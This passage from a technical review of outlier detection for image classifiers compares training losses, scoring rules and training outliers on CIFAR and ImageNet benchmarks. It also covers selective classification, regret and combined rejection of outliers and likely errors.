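On outliers from new sources, the averages hide large differences. These are results from single runs with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and OpenImages as the training outliers:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs | Mean of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Energy loss | 10.4% | 65.6% | 18.6% |
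| Outlier exposure (s3) | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% |
| Background class, s1 | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| Background class, s2 | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% |
| Joint network, s1 | 4.7% | 77.5% | 19.6% |
| Joint network, s2 | 8.6% | 58.8% | 16.0% |

The two background-class rows come from one network, and only the score differs. Replacing s1 with s2 triples the share of accepted house numbers but lowers the share of accepted CIFAR-100 photographs by 17 points. Outlier exposure behaves like s2 on both datasets. The same pattern appears in the averages over five runs. For s1, s2 and outlier exposure, the average shares accepted are 3.9%, 8.5% and 11.4% on house numbers, and 73.0%, 55.4% and 54.4% on CIFAR-100.

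The roles of q and m suggest why. A CIFAR-100 photograph differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph mainly in its subject. A discriminator trained against OpenImages can apparently separate its two datasets without learning much about subjects, so it often gives such a photograph a high q. The classifier is at least sometimes uncertain which class the photograph belongs to, and s2 and s3 use that uncertainty. In this case even the plain classifier, trained without outliers, does better than s1.

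For house numbers, q works well alone, and multiplying it by m makes detection worse. Suppose every ordinary image has a q of at least 0.99, but 6% of them have an m below 0.5. To accept 95% of ordinary images, the threshold on s2 must be below 0.5. A house number with q = 0.6 and m = 0.9 has an s2 of 0.54, so it would be accepted. A threshold of 0.99 on s1 would reject it and still accept every ordinary image.

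This disadvantage should be greater when the classifier is unsure about more of the ordinary images, and it is greater when CIFAR-100 is the ordinary data. CIFAR-100 has 100 labels, and the background-class network classifies 78% of its images correctly, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100, s1 accepts 11.6% of house-number images as ordinary, s2 accepts 37.1% and outlier exposure 47.4%.

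All of the methods fail when CIFAR-100 is the ordinary data and the outliers are CIFAR-10 photographs. A score that ignored the image would accept 95% of the outliers. With a background class, s1 accepts 93.9% and s2 accepts 84.5%, while outlier exposure accepts 84.6%. The plain classifier accepts 80.6%, so training with outliers made detection slightly worse. The joint network's discriminator has an AUROC of 47.8%, which is worse than guessing.

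Which score has the better average therefore depends on the mix of test sets. Over five runs with a background class, s2 averages better than s1 on CIFAR-10 (16.0% against 19.2%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (35.5% against 31.1%). A large enough change in the proportions of house numbers and similar photographs would reverse either result.

The outlier weight shifts the balance between q and m as the theory predicts, with larger weights improving the detection of outliers like those in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by outlier exposure with five weights between 0.1 and 2. With each increase in weight, the networks accepted more CIFAR-100 photographs (rising from 48.4% to 56.0% overall) and fewer new OpenImages photographs (falling from 12.6% to 1.7%). The average acceptance rate over unseen test sets barely changed. When CIFAR-100 was the ordinary data, however, that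 average fell from 52.4% to 33.3%, so tuning the weight can matter more than choosing the loss.

### Sharing layers between the two tasks

Sharing layers between the discriminator and the classifier should make no difference at the population optimum. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by training the two as separate networks and combining their outputs into s3.

| Ordinary data | Separate networks, s3 | Joint network, s3 |
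|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.4% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.9% | 33.1% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from a better discriminator. Pairing the joint network's discriminator with the separately trained plain classifier gave averages of 16.0% and 33.4%, practically the same as for the joint network.

The two discriminators ranked some outliers about equally well but gave very different results when combined with a classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, the separate discriminator accepted 14.3% of house numbers and the joint one 10.8%. When each one's output was multiplied by the same plain classifier's confidence, the acceptance rates rose to 69.4% and 37.0%. This can happen because the results for s3 depend on the values of q, while those for s1 depend only on their order. A discriminator might give house numbers a q of 0.9 and ordinary photographs 0.99, which ranks them well,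 but the difference is too small to outweigh the variation in m.

The classifier inside the joint network has the same optimum as a plain classifier, but with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, its softmax score has an average FPR of 29.3%, compared with 53.0% for the plain classifier. The theory doesn't rule this out, since m is undefined for inputs that never occur in the ordinary data, and shared layers can change how a classifier extrapolates to them. Knowing what a loss estimates therefore doesn't tell us how the trained network will behave on unfamiliar images. The improvement is also unreliable. In the corresponding CIFAR-100 run, the average FPR hardly changed, because the joint network's classifier accepted 97.7% of uniform noise and the plain one only 22.6%.

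Bitterwolf and colleagues say that sharing also improves classification, but the evidence is weak when every image has a label. The joint network averaged 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.1% on CIFAR-100 over five runs, while a plain classifier scored 95.2% and 77.2% in one run.

The benefit is much clearer when labels are scarce. In one experiment, only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images kept their labels. Outlier exposure used only the labelled images, while the joint network also used the unlabelled ones to train its discriminator. Accuracy was 72.5% for outlier exposure and 86.7% for the joint network. The unlabelled images never entered the classifier's loss, so they must have helped through the shared layers. The average FPR was 86.4% for outlier exposure and 28.4% for the joint network's discriminator.

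### Changing the training outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiments twice, once with 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers and once with house numbers. Their published averages cover slightly different test sets in each version, so the table below averages only the five test sets that all three versions share for CIFAR-10: classrooms, uniform noise, smoothed noise, CIFAR-100 photographs and celebrity faces.

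| Training outliers | Outlier exposure | Background class, s1 | Background class, s2 | Joint, s1 | Joint, s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 5.8% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenImages | 10.9% | 14.6% | 12.7% | 15.7% | 12.1% |
| House numbers | 64.9% | 55.3% | 63.2% | 71.7% | 40.4% |

The results differ far more between rows than between columns. The rows aren't perfectly matched, because the 80 Million Tiny Images runs used simpler augmentation and the outlier-exposure network in that row had already been published by Hendrycks and colleagues. But these differences could hardly explain a gap between 6% and 65%. Two plain classifiers in the study average 54.0% and 67.5% on the same five test sets, so outlier exposure trained on house numbers did little or no better than training without outliers.

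Training on 80 Million Tiny Images removes the weakness of s1 on similar photographs. The background-class network accepts 24.8% of CIFAR-100 photographs with s1 and 24.1% with s2, compared with 72.0% for s1 after training on OpenImages. Both CIFAR datasets come from this collection, so the training outliers closely resemble the test outliers, even though Bitterwolf and colleagues excluded the CIFAR images themselves. This is the situation in which s1 should be optimal. New work can't use the collection, because its creators withdrew it after other researchers found offensive images in it.

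With house numbers as the training outliers, the discriminators solved their task perfectly but learned little that transferred. Both s1 scores rejected all the house numbers and accepted all the uniform noise. The joint network's s2 rejected all the noise because its classifier happened to have low confidence on it. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, the same design accepted every noise image. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite these runs as a reason to prefer s2 when the outliers are unknown. On average, s2 helped the joint network. With a background class and CIFAR-10, it raised both the FPR, which is worse, and the AUROC, which is better, so whether it helped depends on the metric.

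Large collections of photographs can fail in the same way. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that shrinking the outlier images with a different interpolation method from the ordinary images was enough to spoil training. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy on its training data by detecting the resizing, but failed on other outliers. Such a discriminator is close to the population optimum for its training outliers, because the density ratio is extreme if every outlier carries a visible trace of its processing.

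Of the four factors in this study, the training outliers affect the results most. Sharing layers changes the average by 5 to 9 points. The choice of score changes the average by only 3 or 4 points in the background-class runs, but can change the result on a single test set by more than 20 points. The loss matters least once the score is fixed. When all three designs use s3, their five-run averages range from 15.5% to 16.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.2% to 35.6% on CIFAR-100.

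### Which training outliers help most

Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, tested which training outliers matter most. He sorted about 30,000 ImageNet photographs into groups by how closely they resembled a known class. He measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between a photograph's internal features in a plain CIFAR-10 network and the average features of the nearest class. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction. He then trained a network by outlier exposure on each group and tested it on outliers similar to CIFAR-10.

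| Training outliers | Number of images | AUROC | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Similarity 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,289 | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| Similarity 0.7 to 0.85 | 15,526 | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| Similarity 0.85 to 1 | 13,035 | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| All | 29,850 | 94.1% | 94.2% |

Training on the outliers most like a known class (type C in the farm example) gave the full benefit with less than half of the images. Abrahao concludes that outlier exposure works by calibrating the boundary of the ordinary data, not by covering the space of possible outliers. This makes sense for test outliers close to the ordinary data, since estimating the density ratio near that boundary requires training outliers from there.

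But the experiment supports a weaker claim than the conclusion. The group that barely helped is also less than a tenth the size of the others, and the low classification accuracy with this group suggests that training on so few outliers went badly in general. The middle group did almost as well as the most similar one. Abrahao acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of similarity and sample size, and calls the evidence qualitative. The experiment also provides no evidence about very different outliers, for which broad coverage might matter more.

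Another result in *GEODE* shows that a method can score higher when its training and test outliers share a source. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and ImageNet photographs as the training outliers, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 99.9% on ImageNet photographs from other categories but only 77.4% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the training outliers with scene photographs from another collection, Places365, lowered the figures to 95.2% and 75.1%. Abrahao's method, which makes artificial outliers by shuffling internal features between ordinary images, reached 78.5% on CIFAR-10. So on the test set that doesn't share a source with the training outliers, real outliers gave no advantage over artificial ones. The 99.9% on ImageNet photographs probably reflects something other than the unfamiliar objects in them, as with the traces of resizing.

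### Apple leaves and larger images

Shah's apple-leaf study appears to contradict the finding that the loss matters little. Its networks were all ResNet-18s. The methods with outliers all trained on the same 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, whose creators selected photographs that ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel. The AUROCs on three unseen kinds of outlier were:

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
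|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, softmax score | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per label, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy loss | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra outlier class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The extra class is almost perfect, and outlier exposure is far behind on flowers. But the extra class and the energy loss each estimate a strictly increasing function of q, so what they estimate can't explain the gap between these two.

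Differences in the training procedures might explain why the networks behave differently. The network with an outlier class started again from weights trained on ImageNet, while the outlier-exposure and energy networks started from the finished leaf classifier and used a lower learning rate. The outlier-class network also had a separate yes-or-no output for each label instead of a softmax. That change alone, without any outliers, nearly doubled the AUROC on flowers (second row). Shah reports no repeated runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

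Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound and excludes it from the ranking, on the grounds that it needs labelled outliers. This is hard to justify, because outlier exposure and the energy loss used the same images and also needed them to be labelled as outliers. A fairer comparison would start all three methods from the same weights with the same type of output.

Several studies test both outlier exposure and the energy loss, and which one scores higher varies. The next table gives the average AUROC in each case. The test outliers differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

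| Study | Ordinary data | Training outliers | Outlier exposure | Energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 90.4% | 88.7% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 91.7% | 91.7% |
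| Shen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 97.5% | 90.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | ImageNet, 1,000 labels | A larger ImageNet collection | 81.6% | 79.9% |
| Shah | Apple leaves | ImageNet-O | 87.7% | 94.4% |

If estimating q alone gave the energy loss an advantage, that advantage should be clearest where the test outliers resemble the training outliers. The 80 Million Tiny Images rows come closest to this case, and in them the two losses perform almost equally.

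All of these losses look weaker on full-sized ImageNet photographs. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-50, outlier exposure lowered the FPR of the softmax score from 75.2% to 61.9%. Mahalanobis++, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the ordinary data, had an FPR of 49.5% on the original network, without training outliers. The original network was also less accurate (68.7%, compared with 75.9% after outlier exposure), so some of the gain may come from better classification.

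These results suggest that the internal features contain information about outliers that is missing from the K outputs. A loss on the outputs doesn't necessarily preserve this information. Abrahao found that outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 88.0% to 94.9% but lowered that of a nearest-neighbour score, which uses distances between features, from 90.6% to 88.9%. The PFS method gave a more extreme result. It moves the features of outliers into directions that don't affect the last layer's output. On the same network, the softmax score had an AUROC of 93.8% and the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 14.4%.

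Shen and colleagues' two-subspace method, which works directly on the features, reached an FPR of 36.3% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 its FPR was 4.4%, compared with 13.8% for outlier exposure. When the original ImageNet network was frozen and only the two subspaces were trained, the FPR was 46.8%. So a large part of the improvement over the softmax score came from using the existing features differently, and the rest came from retraining the network. The second subspace contributed fairly little, since a version with only the ordinary subspace reached 38.2%.

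Even this advantage depends on the outliers. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the ordinary data and 800 others as the training outliers, their method had a lower FPR than outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%) but also a lower AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%). Which method is better in that test depends on the threshold.

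## Rejecting likely errors versus rejecting unfamiliar inputs

In the comparisons so far, an ordinary image counts as handled correctly whenever the detector accepts it, even if the classifier then mislabels it. Anyone who acts on the labels also wants to avoid wrong ones. Selective classification is the task of declining to answer on inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong, and its optimal rule can conflict badly with the density ratio.

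### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and declining to answer costs c, perhaps because a person then has to look at the picture. If the classifier answers y on an ordinary input x, its expected cost is 1 − p(y | x, in). The most likely label has the lowest expected cost, 1 − m(x). Declining is therefore cheaper when

1 − m(x) > c

Paplhám and colleagues credit this rule to Chow (1970). With four labels, m is never below 0.25, so a classifier should always answer if the loss for declining is 0.75 or more.

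Narasimhan and colleagues minimize errors under a limit on the share of inputs declined, instead of assigning a penalty to declining. The solution is the same, for the reason behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Declining x uses up p_in(x) of the allowed share and removes p_in(x) · (1 − m(x)) of the errors. The ratio of errors removed to share used is 1 − m(x), so the best inputs to decline are those with the lowest m.

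On the farm, an ideal classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary pictures of type A, 75% of type B, 10% of type C and 60% of type D. Chow's rule declines B first, then D, C and A. The density-ratio rule flags D first, then C, A and B, so the input that one rule rejects first is the one that the other rejects last. This is what happens if each rule rejects 30% of ordinary pictures:

| Rule | Rejected | Errors among accepted ordinary pictures | Outliers caught |
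|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | nothing | 29.5% | 0% |
| Chow's rule | B | 10.0% | 2% |
| Density ratio | D, C and a fifth of A | 35.0% | 94% |

Each rule works well for its own task and very badly for the other's. The density-ratio rule gives a higher error rate than accepting everything, because it keeps all the foggy pictures and discards some easy ones.

### Low confidence and unknown labels

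Low label confidence might still reveal unfamiliar inputs, since a classifier trained without foxes would plausibly give a fox similar probabilities of being a cat or a dog. Narasimhan and colleagues test this idea on open-set classification, which seems the most favourable case for it. All inputs come from one distribution over several labels, but the training data omit every example of one label, and the detector should flag inputs with that label.

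Let the known labels be cat and dog, and let fox be the missing one. The training data contain no foxes, so the classifier learns the probability of each label given that the animal is not a fox:

p(cat | x, in) = p(cat | x) / [1 − p(fox | x)]

Here are two pictures:

| Picture | p(cat) | p(dog) | p(fox) | Label confidence m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90 |
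| Second | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53 |

The first picture probably shows a fox, but an ideal classifier assigns "cat" 90% confidence. The second is almost certainly a cat or a dog, but the classifier's confidence is only 53%. Any threshold on m that accepts the second picture also accepts the first. If the stream consists of these two pictures in equal numbers, m has an AUROC of 0.07 for telling known animals from foxes, while the density ratio has 0.93.

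Dividing by 1 − p(fox | x) puts the pictures in the wrong order because it turns a small probability of "cat" into a large one whenever "cat" is much more likely than "dog". Without the division, the largest known-label probability would be 0.09 for the first picture and 0.50 for the second, which is the right order. These values are the product score s2, which a background-class network trained with foxes as outliers would estimate.

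Lemma 3.2 of Narasimhan and colleagues gives the best detector for this problem, which flags x when the probability of the missing label exceeds some t. The value of t depends on how common that label is and on the costs of the two errors. They then rewrite the condition in terms of confidence. The detector flags x when

m(x) ≥ [1 / (1 − t)] · (the largest probability of a known label at x)

With t = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.18 for the first picture, which is below its confidence of 0.90, so the detector flags it. The right-hand side is 1.00 for the second picture, so the detector accepts it.

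They describe this as the precise opposite of the usual baseline, because the best detector flags inputs whose confidence is above a threshold. The formula does have that form, but high confidence isn't generally a bad sign, because the threshold varies with x and contains the same label probability as m does. This probability cancels, leaving only the probability of "fox" to compare with t.

In their Example 3.3, all known labels are equally likely at every input, so m is the same everywhere. A threshold on m therefore either accepts everything or rejects everything, however likely the missing label is. (The paper prints the condition for rejection with its inequality reversed, which doesn't affect the point.) More generally, Lemma 3.4 shows that for any threshold on m, there are label probabilities for which the resulting detector disagrees with the best one. The lemma proves only that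 such cases exist, not how often they occur in real data. Narasimhan and colleagues add that the largest logit can fail in the same way, because it also contains no information about p_out.

Confidence does help when ambiguous inputs are rare in the ordinary data and more common among the outliers. Suppose the fog on the farm lifts and type B gets an m of 0.95, like type A, with everything else unchanged. The AUROC of m then rises from 0.624 to 0.902, almost the maximum of 0.904. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs fit this pattern. But a classifier trained only on ordinary inputs provides no way to check whether ambiguous inputs are more common among the outliers.

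### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Besides label confidence, Li and colleagues also criticise scores based on the distance between an input's internal features and those of the training data, since neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution. They argue that changing the scoring formula cannot fix this, because training does not require a classifier to learn features that don't help separate its known labels.

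They found ordinary inputs with high label uncertainty in ImageNet, where many photographs show several labelled things at once. Networks were much less confident on these photographs than on others, and distinguished them from images of unfamiliar categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also found outliers with low label uncertainty. On pictures of striped textures, scores based on the logits did about as well as guessing. Across 14 pretrained networks and three outlier datasets, the softmax score had an average FPR of 66.5%.

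A network's features can also fail to separate outliers from ordinary images. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. But its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting dogs. To measure the overlap in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ordinary images from those of the actual test outliers, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. Even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this error was over 5% on the hardest outliers.

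"Irreducible" is too strong here, because a nonlinear detector could use differences that a linear classifier misses. The experiment is better evidence of how much the choice of features matters. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the distance-based detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required the test outliers, and the directions that suited one outlier dataset made detection worse on others.

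Another popular approach measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, while outliers stay just as unfamiliar. They demonstrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer. With more training data, the distribution narrowed and outlier detection got worse. The argument assumes that ordinary data eventually determine the whole model. This is true of a single linear layer on fixed features, but not of an unrestricted model, because no amount of ordinary data determines its output on inputs that never occur in those data.

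Li and colleagues say that outlier exposure leaves the model misspecified because all its outputs still refer to known labels. The population optimum supports this claim, as the euro coins and poker chips illustrated. But a discriminator, a background class and the energy loss all estimate q(x) or an increasing function of it, and q(x) is an answer to the question that Li and colleagues say detectors should address.

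They therefore object to an extra outlier class for a different reason, namely that the training outliers may not resemble the test outliers. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. It could flag bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but it often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network was trained for the right task but with the wrong p_out, and a different loss would not have fixed this, because the training data would still have contained no outliers like hamsters.

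### Accuracy on shifted images

Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure made classifiers less accurate on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, which detection benchmarks don't measure. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using photographs from a 597-class ImageNet collection as the outliers. They then tested the classifiers on two other collections of photographs with the same classes, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these shifted images by over 10%, averaged over three runs. It improved detection on most of the outlier datasets, though not on handwritten digits.

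An ideal network would still predict the same labels wherever q is positive. But if a shifted photograph looks more like the training outliers than like the ordinary data, q is close to zero and the ideal output is nearly uniform. The most likely label is then only slightly more probable than the others, so a small error in the network's output can change the predicted label. This may explain why accuracy falls most on shifted images.

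It doesn't explain why accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly in their experiment. Lee and colleagues found no such loss, and Abrahao found only a small one when he used all of his training outliers. The size of the effect probably depends on the outliers and the training procedure, so the 10% figure is a reason for caution but may not be typical.

If a farm camera's classifier can still recognise a dog in the snow, flagging the picture is an unnecessary alarm, and making the network less certain about it is harmful. Li and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whether a system should handle changes such as snow or report them.

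### Detecting errors instead of outliers

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make nearly the opposite complaint. In most papers on outlier detection, the stated goal is to prevent a classifier's mistakes, but the experiments test whether a score can separate two datasets. These tests give a detector no credit for flagging an ordinary image that the classifier mislabels, and penalize it for accepting a shifted image that the classifier labels correctly.

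They propose to measure the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. In their experiments, which included animal photographs from camera traps, tissue samples and corrupted images, no published method beat plain softmax confidence across the range of failures. For example, on new CIFAR-100 images, a small convolutional network averaged 7.0% error with softmax confidence and 8.8% with the largest logit, a score used in outlier detection. The logit did better when the inputs to reject differed greatly from the ordinary data. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and house numbers as the outliers, its average error was 42.1%, compared with 42.9% for softmax confidence.

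Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can make the softmax score worse at detecting errors. Very confident networks produce probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, which creates ties. For one large network on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. A new method could easily appear better than softmax confidence just because of this rounding.

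These results agree with Chow's rule, which makes m the right score for label errors, and estimates of m work well for that purpose. They don't contradict Li and colleagues, who evaluate the same score on a different task. Jaeger and colleagues did not test networks trained on example outliers, so their study shows a conflict between scores but not how outlier training affects error detection.

### Errors that a better classifier would avoid

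Chow's rule uses the true label probabilities, but a trained classifier may choose a label that is not the most likely one. Suppose the four labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at D, and the classifier chooses the second, so it is wrong 70% of the time. Choosing the most likely label would still be wrong 60% of the time, so better training could remove only 10 percentage points of the error.

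Paplhám and colleagues write this as T(x) = A(x) + E(x). T is the classifier's expected loss at x, and A is the lowest expected loss any classifier could achieve there, known as aleatoric uncertainty. The difference, E, is the regret, which they define as epistemic uncertainty. When the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 otherwise, A(x) = 1 − m(x). Selective prediction should reject inputs with high T, and someone looking for avoidable errors should reject inputs with high E. Outlier detection should use the density ratio instead. Paplhám and colleagues cite Li and colleagues for this distinction.

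They prove that one family of rules covers selective prediction, the search for avoidable errors and everything in between. The goal is to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the average loss on them at or below r and the average regret at or below γ. Let w(x) be the probability of answering at x. The two limits are then

Σ_x p_in(x) w(x) [T(x) − r] ≤ 0 and Σ_x p_in(x) w(x) [E(x) − γ] ≤ 0

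Attach a price μ to exceeding the first limit and a price ν to exceeding the second, neither of them negative. These are Lagrange multipliers. The problem becomes one of maximising

Σ_x p_in(x) w(x) [1 − μ(T(x) − r) − ν(E(x) − γ)]

which we can do at each input separately, by answering when the bracket is positive. Substituting A + E for T and collecting terms, the rule is to answer when μA(x) + (μ + ν)E(x) is small enough. Dividing by 2μ + ν gives

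(1 − λ) A(x) + λ E(x) ≤ τ, with λ = (μ + ν) / (2μ + ν)

If only the loss matters, ν is zero, λ is 1/2, and the rule is a threshold on T. If only the regret matters, μ is zero, λ is 1, and the rule is a threshold on E. The weight λ can't fall below 1/2 because regret is already part of the loss, so a separate limit on regret can only make it count for more. (The theorem assumes that ties have probability zero, which avoids coin tosses. If neither limit has any effect, the rule is to answer everything.)

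On the farm, B has A = 0.75 because all four labels are equally likely, and E = 0 because no choice of label is worse than another. D has A = 0.60 and E = 0.10. The rule rejects B before D if λ is below 0.6, and D before B if it is above 0.6. The rule doesn't involve p_out, so no choice of λ makes it an outlier detector.

To see whether the tasks differ in practice, Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty on datasets with several human labels per image. On CIFAR-10, they ranked the methods by how well their estimates performed on each task and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

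| Rankings compared, CIFAR-10 | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Finding regret, two sets of training runs | 0.93 |
| Finding regret and selective prediction | 0.96 |
| Finding regret and detecting similar outliers | 0.18 |
| Finding regret and detecting very different outliers | 0.04 |

With only fourteen methods, unrelated rankings often have correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 by chance, so the correlations in the last two rows could reflect weak agreement or none, but they do rule out close agreement. A benchmark for outlier detection is therefore a poor guide to which method finds avoidable errors on CIFAR-10. Agreement was better on a dataset of faces labelled with apparent ages, with correlations of 0.64 for similar outliers and 0.47 for very different ones.

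Selective prediction and finding regret agree so well on CIFAR-10 because regret makes up 69% of the typical network's loss there, and regret and loss rank the images almost identically. When Paplhám and colleagues trained on the full distribution of human labels for a dataset of tree photographs, regret fell to 23% of the loss and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25. On most of their datasets, even perfect knowledge of regret was no better than random choice, or was worse, for deciding which images to label next, because a label's value depends on how much it improves predictions on other images.

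### What outlier training does to error detection

After outlier exposure, a low softmax score may indicate either an outlier or an ambiguous ordinary input. The ideal score for this training is s3(x) = q(x) m(x) + (1 − q(x))/K, whereas error detection calls for m(x). The two are identical where q = 1, so outlier exposure should not harm error detection if the training outliers never resemble ordinary data, but it can if they do. Suppose there are ten labels, and one ordinary input has q = 1 and m = 0.7 while another has q = 0.6 and m = 0.9. Their s3 scores are 0.70 and 0.58, so a detector using s3 rejects the second input first, although the first is three times as likely to be misclassified.

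Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *OpenMix* by training several networks with and without outlier exposure. The outliers were 300,000 web images from which other researchers had removed the CIFAR classes. The FPR here is the share of misclassified images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correctly classified ones. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised it by 4 to 9 points for all three architectures, and on CIFAR-100 by 5 to 8 points.

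The damage is less clear by other measures. For a Wide Residual Network on CIFAR-10, the FPR rose from 30.2% to 38.8%, but in both cases the AUROC was 93.1% and the error among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.48%. On CIFAR-100, every measure got worse. The same architecture's AUROC fell from 88.5% to 86.4%, and its average error rose from 4.7% to 5.8%.

The web images should overlap little with CIFAR, so the population optimum predicts a smaller effect than this. Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to a change in how the network's features are arranged. Outlier exposure made each class more compact relative to the distances between classes, which helps separate outliers but may mix misclassified images with correctly classified ones. They also observed that confidence fell on correctly classified images. That alone can't explain the result, because lowering all confidences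 without changing their order would not change the AUROC or FPR.

Their own method, OpenMix, changes both the target and the outliers. It blends an ordinary image with an outlier, pixel by pixel, and divides the target probability in the same proportions between the image's label and an extra outlier class. At test time, the score is the largest probability among the ordinary labels. By testing each change separately with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues showed how much the target matters:

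| Training outliers | Target for the outlier part | AUROC for errors | FPR for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.1% | 43.3% |
| Original images | Equal label probabilities | 90.0% | 46.9% |
| Original images | Extra class | 91.2% | 40.0% |
| Blended images | Equal label probabilities | 87.1% | 61.8% |
| Blended images | Extra class | 92.1% | 39.6% |

Blended images lie close to the ordinary data, where it is easiest to confuse the two meanings of a low softmax score, a likely error and an unfamiliar input. Training on them makes error detection much worse when the target is equal label probabilities, but improves it when the target is an extra class. The theory also roughly predicts the small gain from original images and an extra class, since the score is then q(x) m(x), which is close to m(x) if q is near 1 on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-100, however, this combination lowered accuracy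 from 73.3% to 71.4%, and the average error among accepted images rose despite a slightly higher AUROC.

Some of OpenMix's advantage comes from better classification. It raised the Wide Residual Network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.9% to 97.2%, so there were fewer and different errors to detect. Jaeger and colleagues warn that such differences make AUROCs for error detection hard to compare between networks. But accuracy doesn't explain all of the advantage. RegMixup, a blending method that uses no outliers, reached 97.1% accuracy and still had an FPR of 37.5%, compared with 22.1% for OpenMix.

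The price is weaker outlier detection. These are the shares of each kind of failure that the Wide Residual Network accepted on CIFAR-10, with the outlier column averaged over six datasets:

| Training | Misclassified images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 38.8% | 3.5% |
| OpenMix | 22.1% | 16.9% |

OpenMix improves on the plain classifier in both columns, but it accepts almost five times as many outliers as outlier exposure does. Which network is preferable depends on how many inputs are outliers and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

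## One rule for rejecting outliers and likely errors together

For each input, a deployed system either answers or declines. Combined rejection judges that decision by two kinds of error, giving a wrong label and answering on an outlier. Papers call this problem selective classification with out-of-distribution detection, or SCOD. Once we specify how serious each error is relative to the other, there is a best rule that depends only on the label confidence m and the density ratio r.

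### Two versions of the problem

Both published versions weight accepted outliers by α and errors on ordinary inputs by 1 − α, but they limit rejections differently.

Narasimhan and colleagues limit the share of the whole stream that the system may reject, ordinary inputs and outliers together. Within that limit, they minimise

(1 − α) · (share of ordinary inputs accepted and mislabelled) + α · (share of outliers accepted)

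Franc and colleagues require the system to accept at least a share ρ of ordinary inputs, and minimise

(1 − α) · (error rate among accepted ordinary inputs) + α · (share of outliers accepted)

They prefer this version because none of its quantities depends on how common outliers are, which is usually unknown and can change over time. But the version doesn't control how much work the rejections create. Suppose the farm detector accepts types A and B and rejects C and D. It always accepts 80% of ordinary pictures, but it rejects about 21% of all pictures if outliers make up 1% of the stream, and 56.5% if they make up half. If people have to look at every rejected picture, a limit on total rejections is more natural.

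### Deriving the rule

In both versions, the system should give the most likely label whenever it answers. What remains is a(x), the probability of accepting x.

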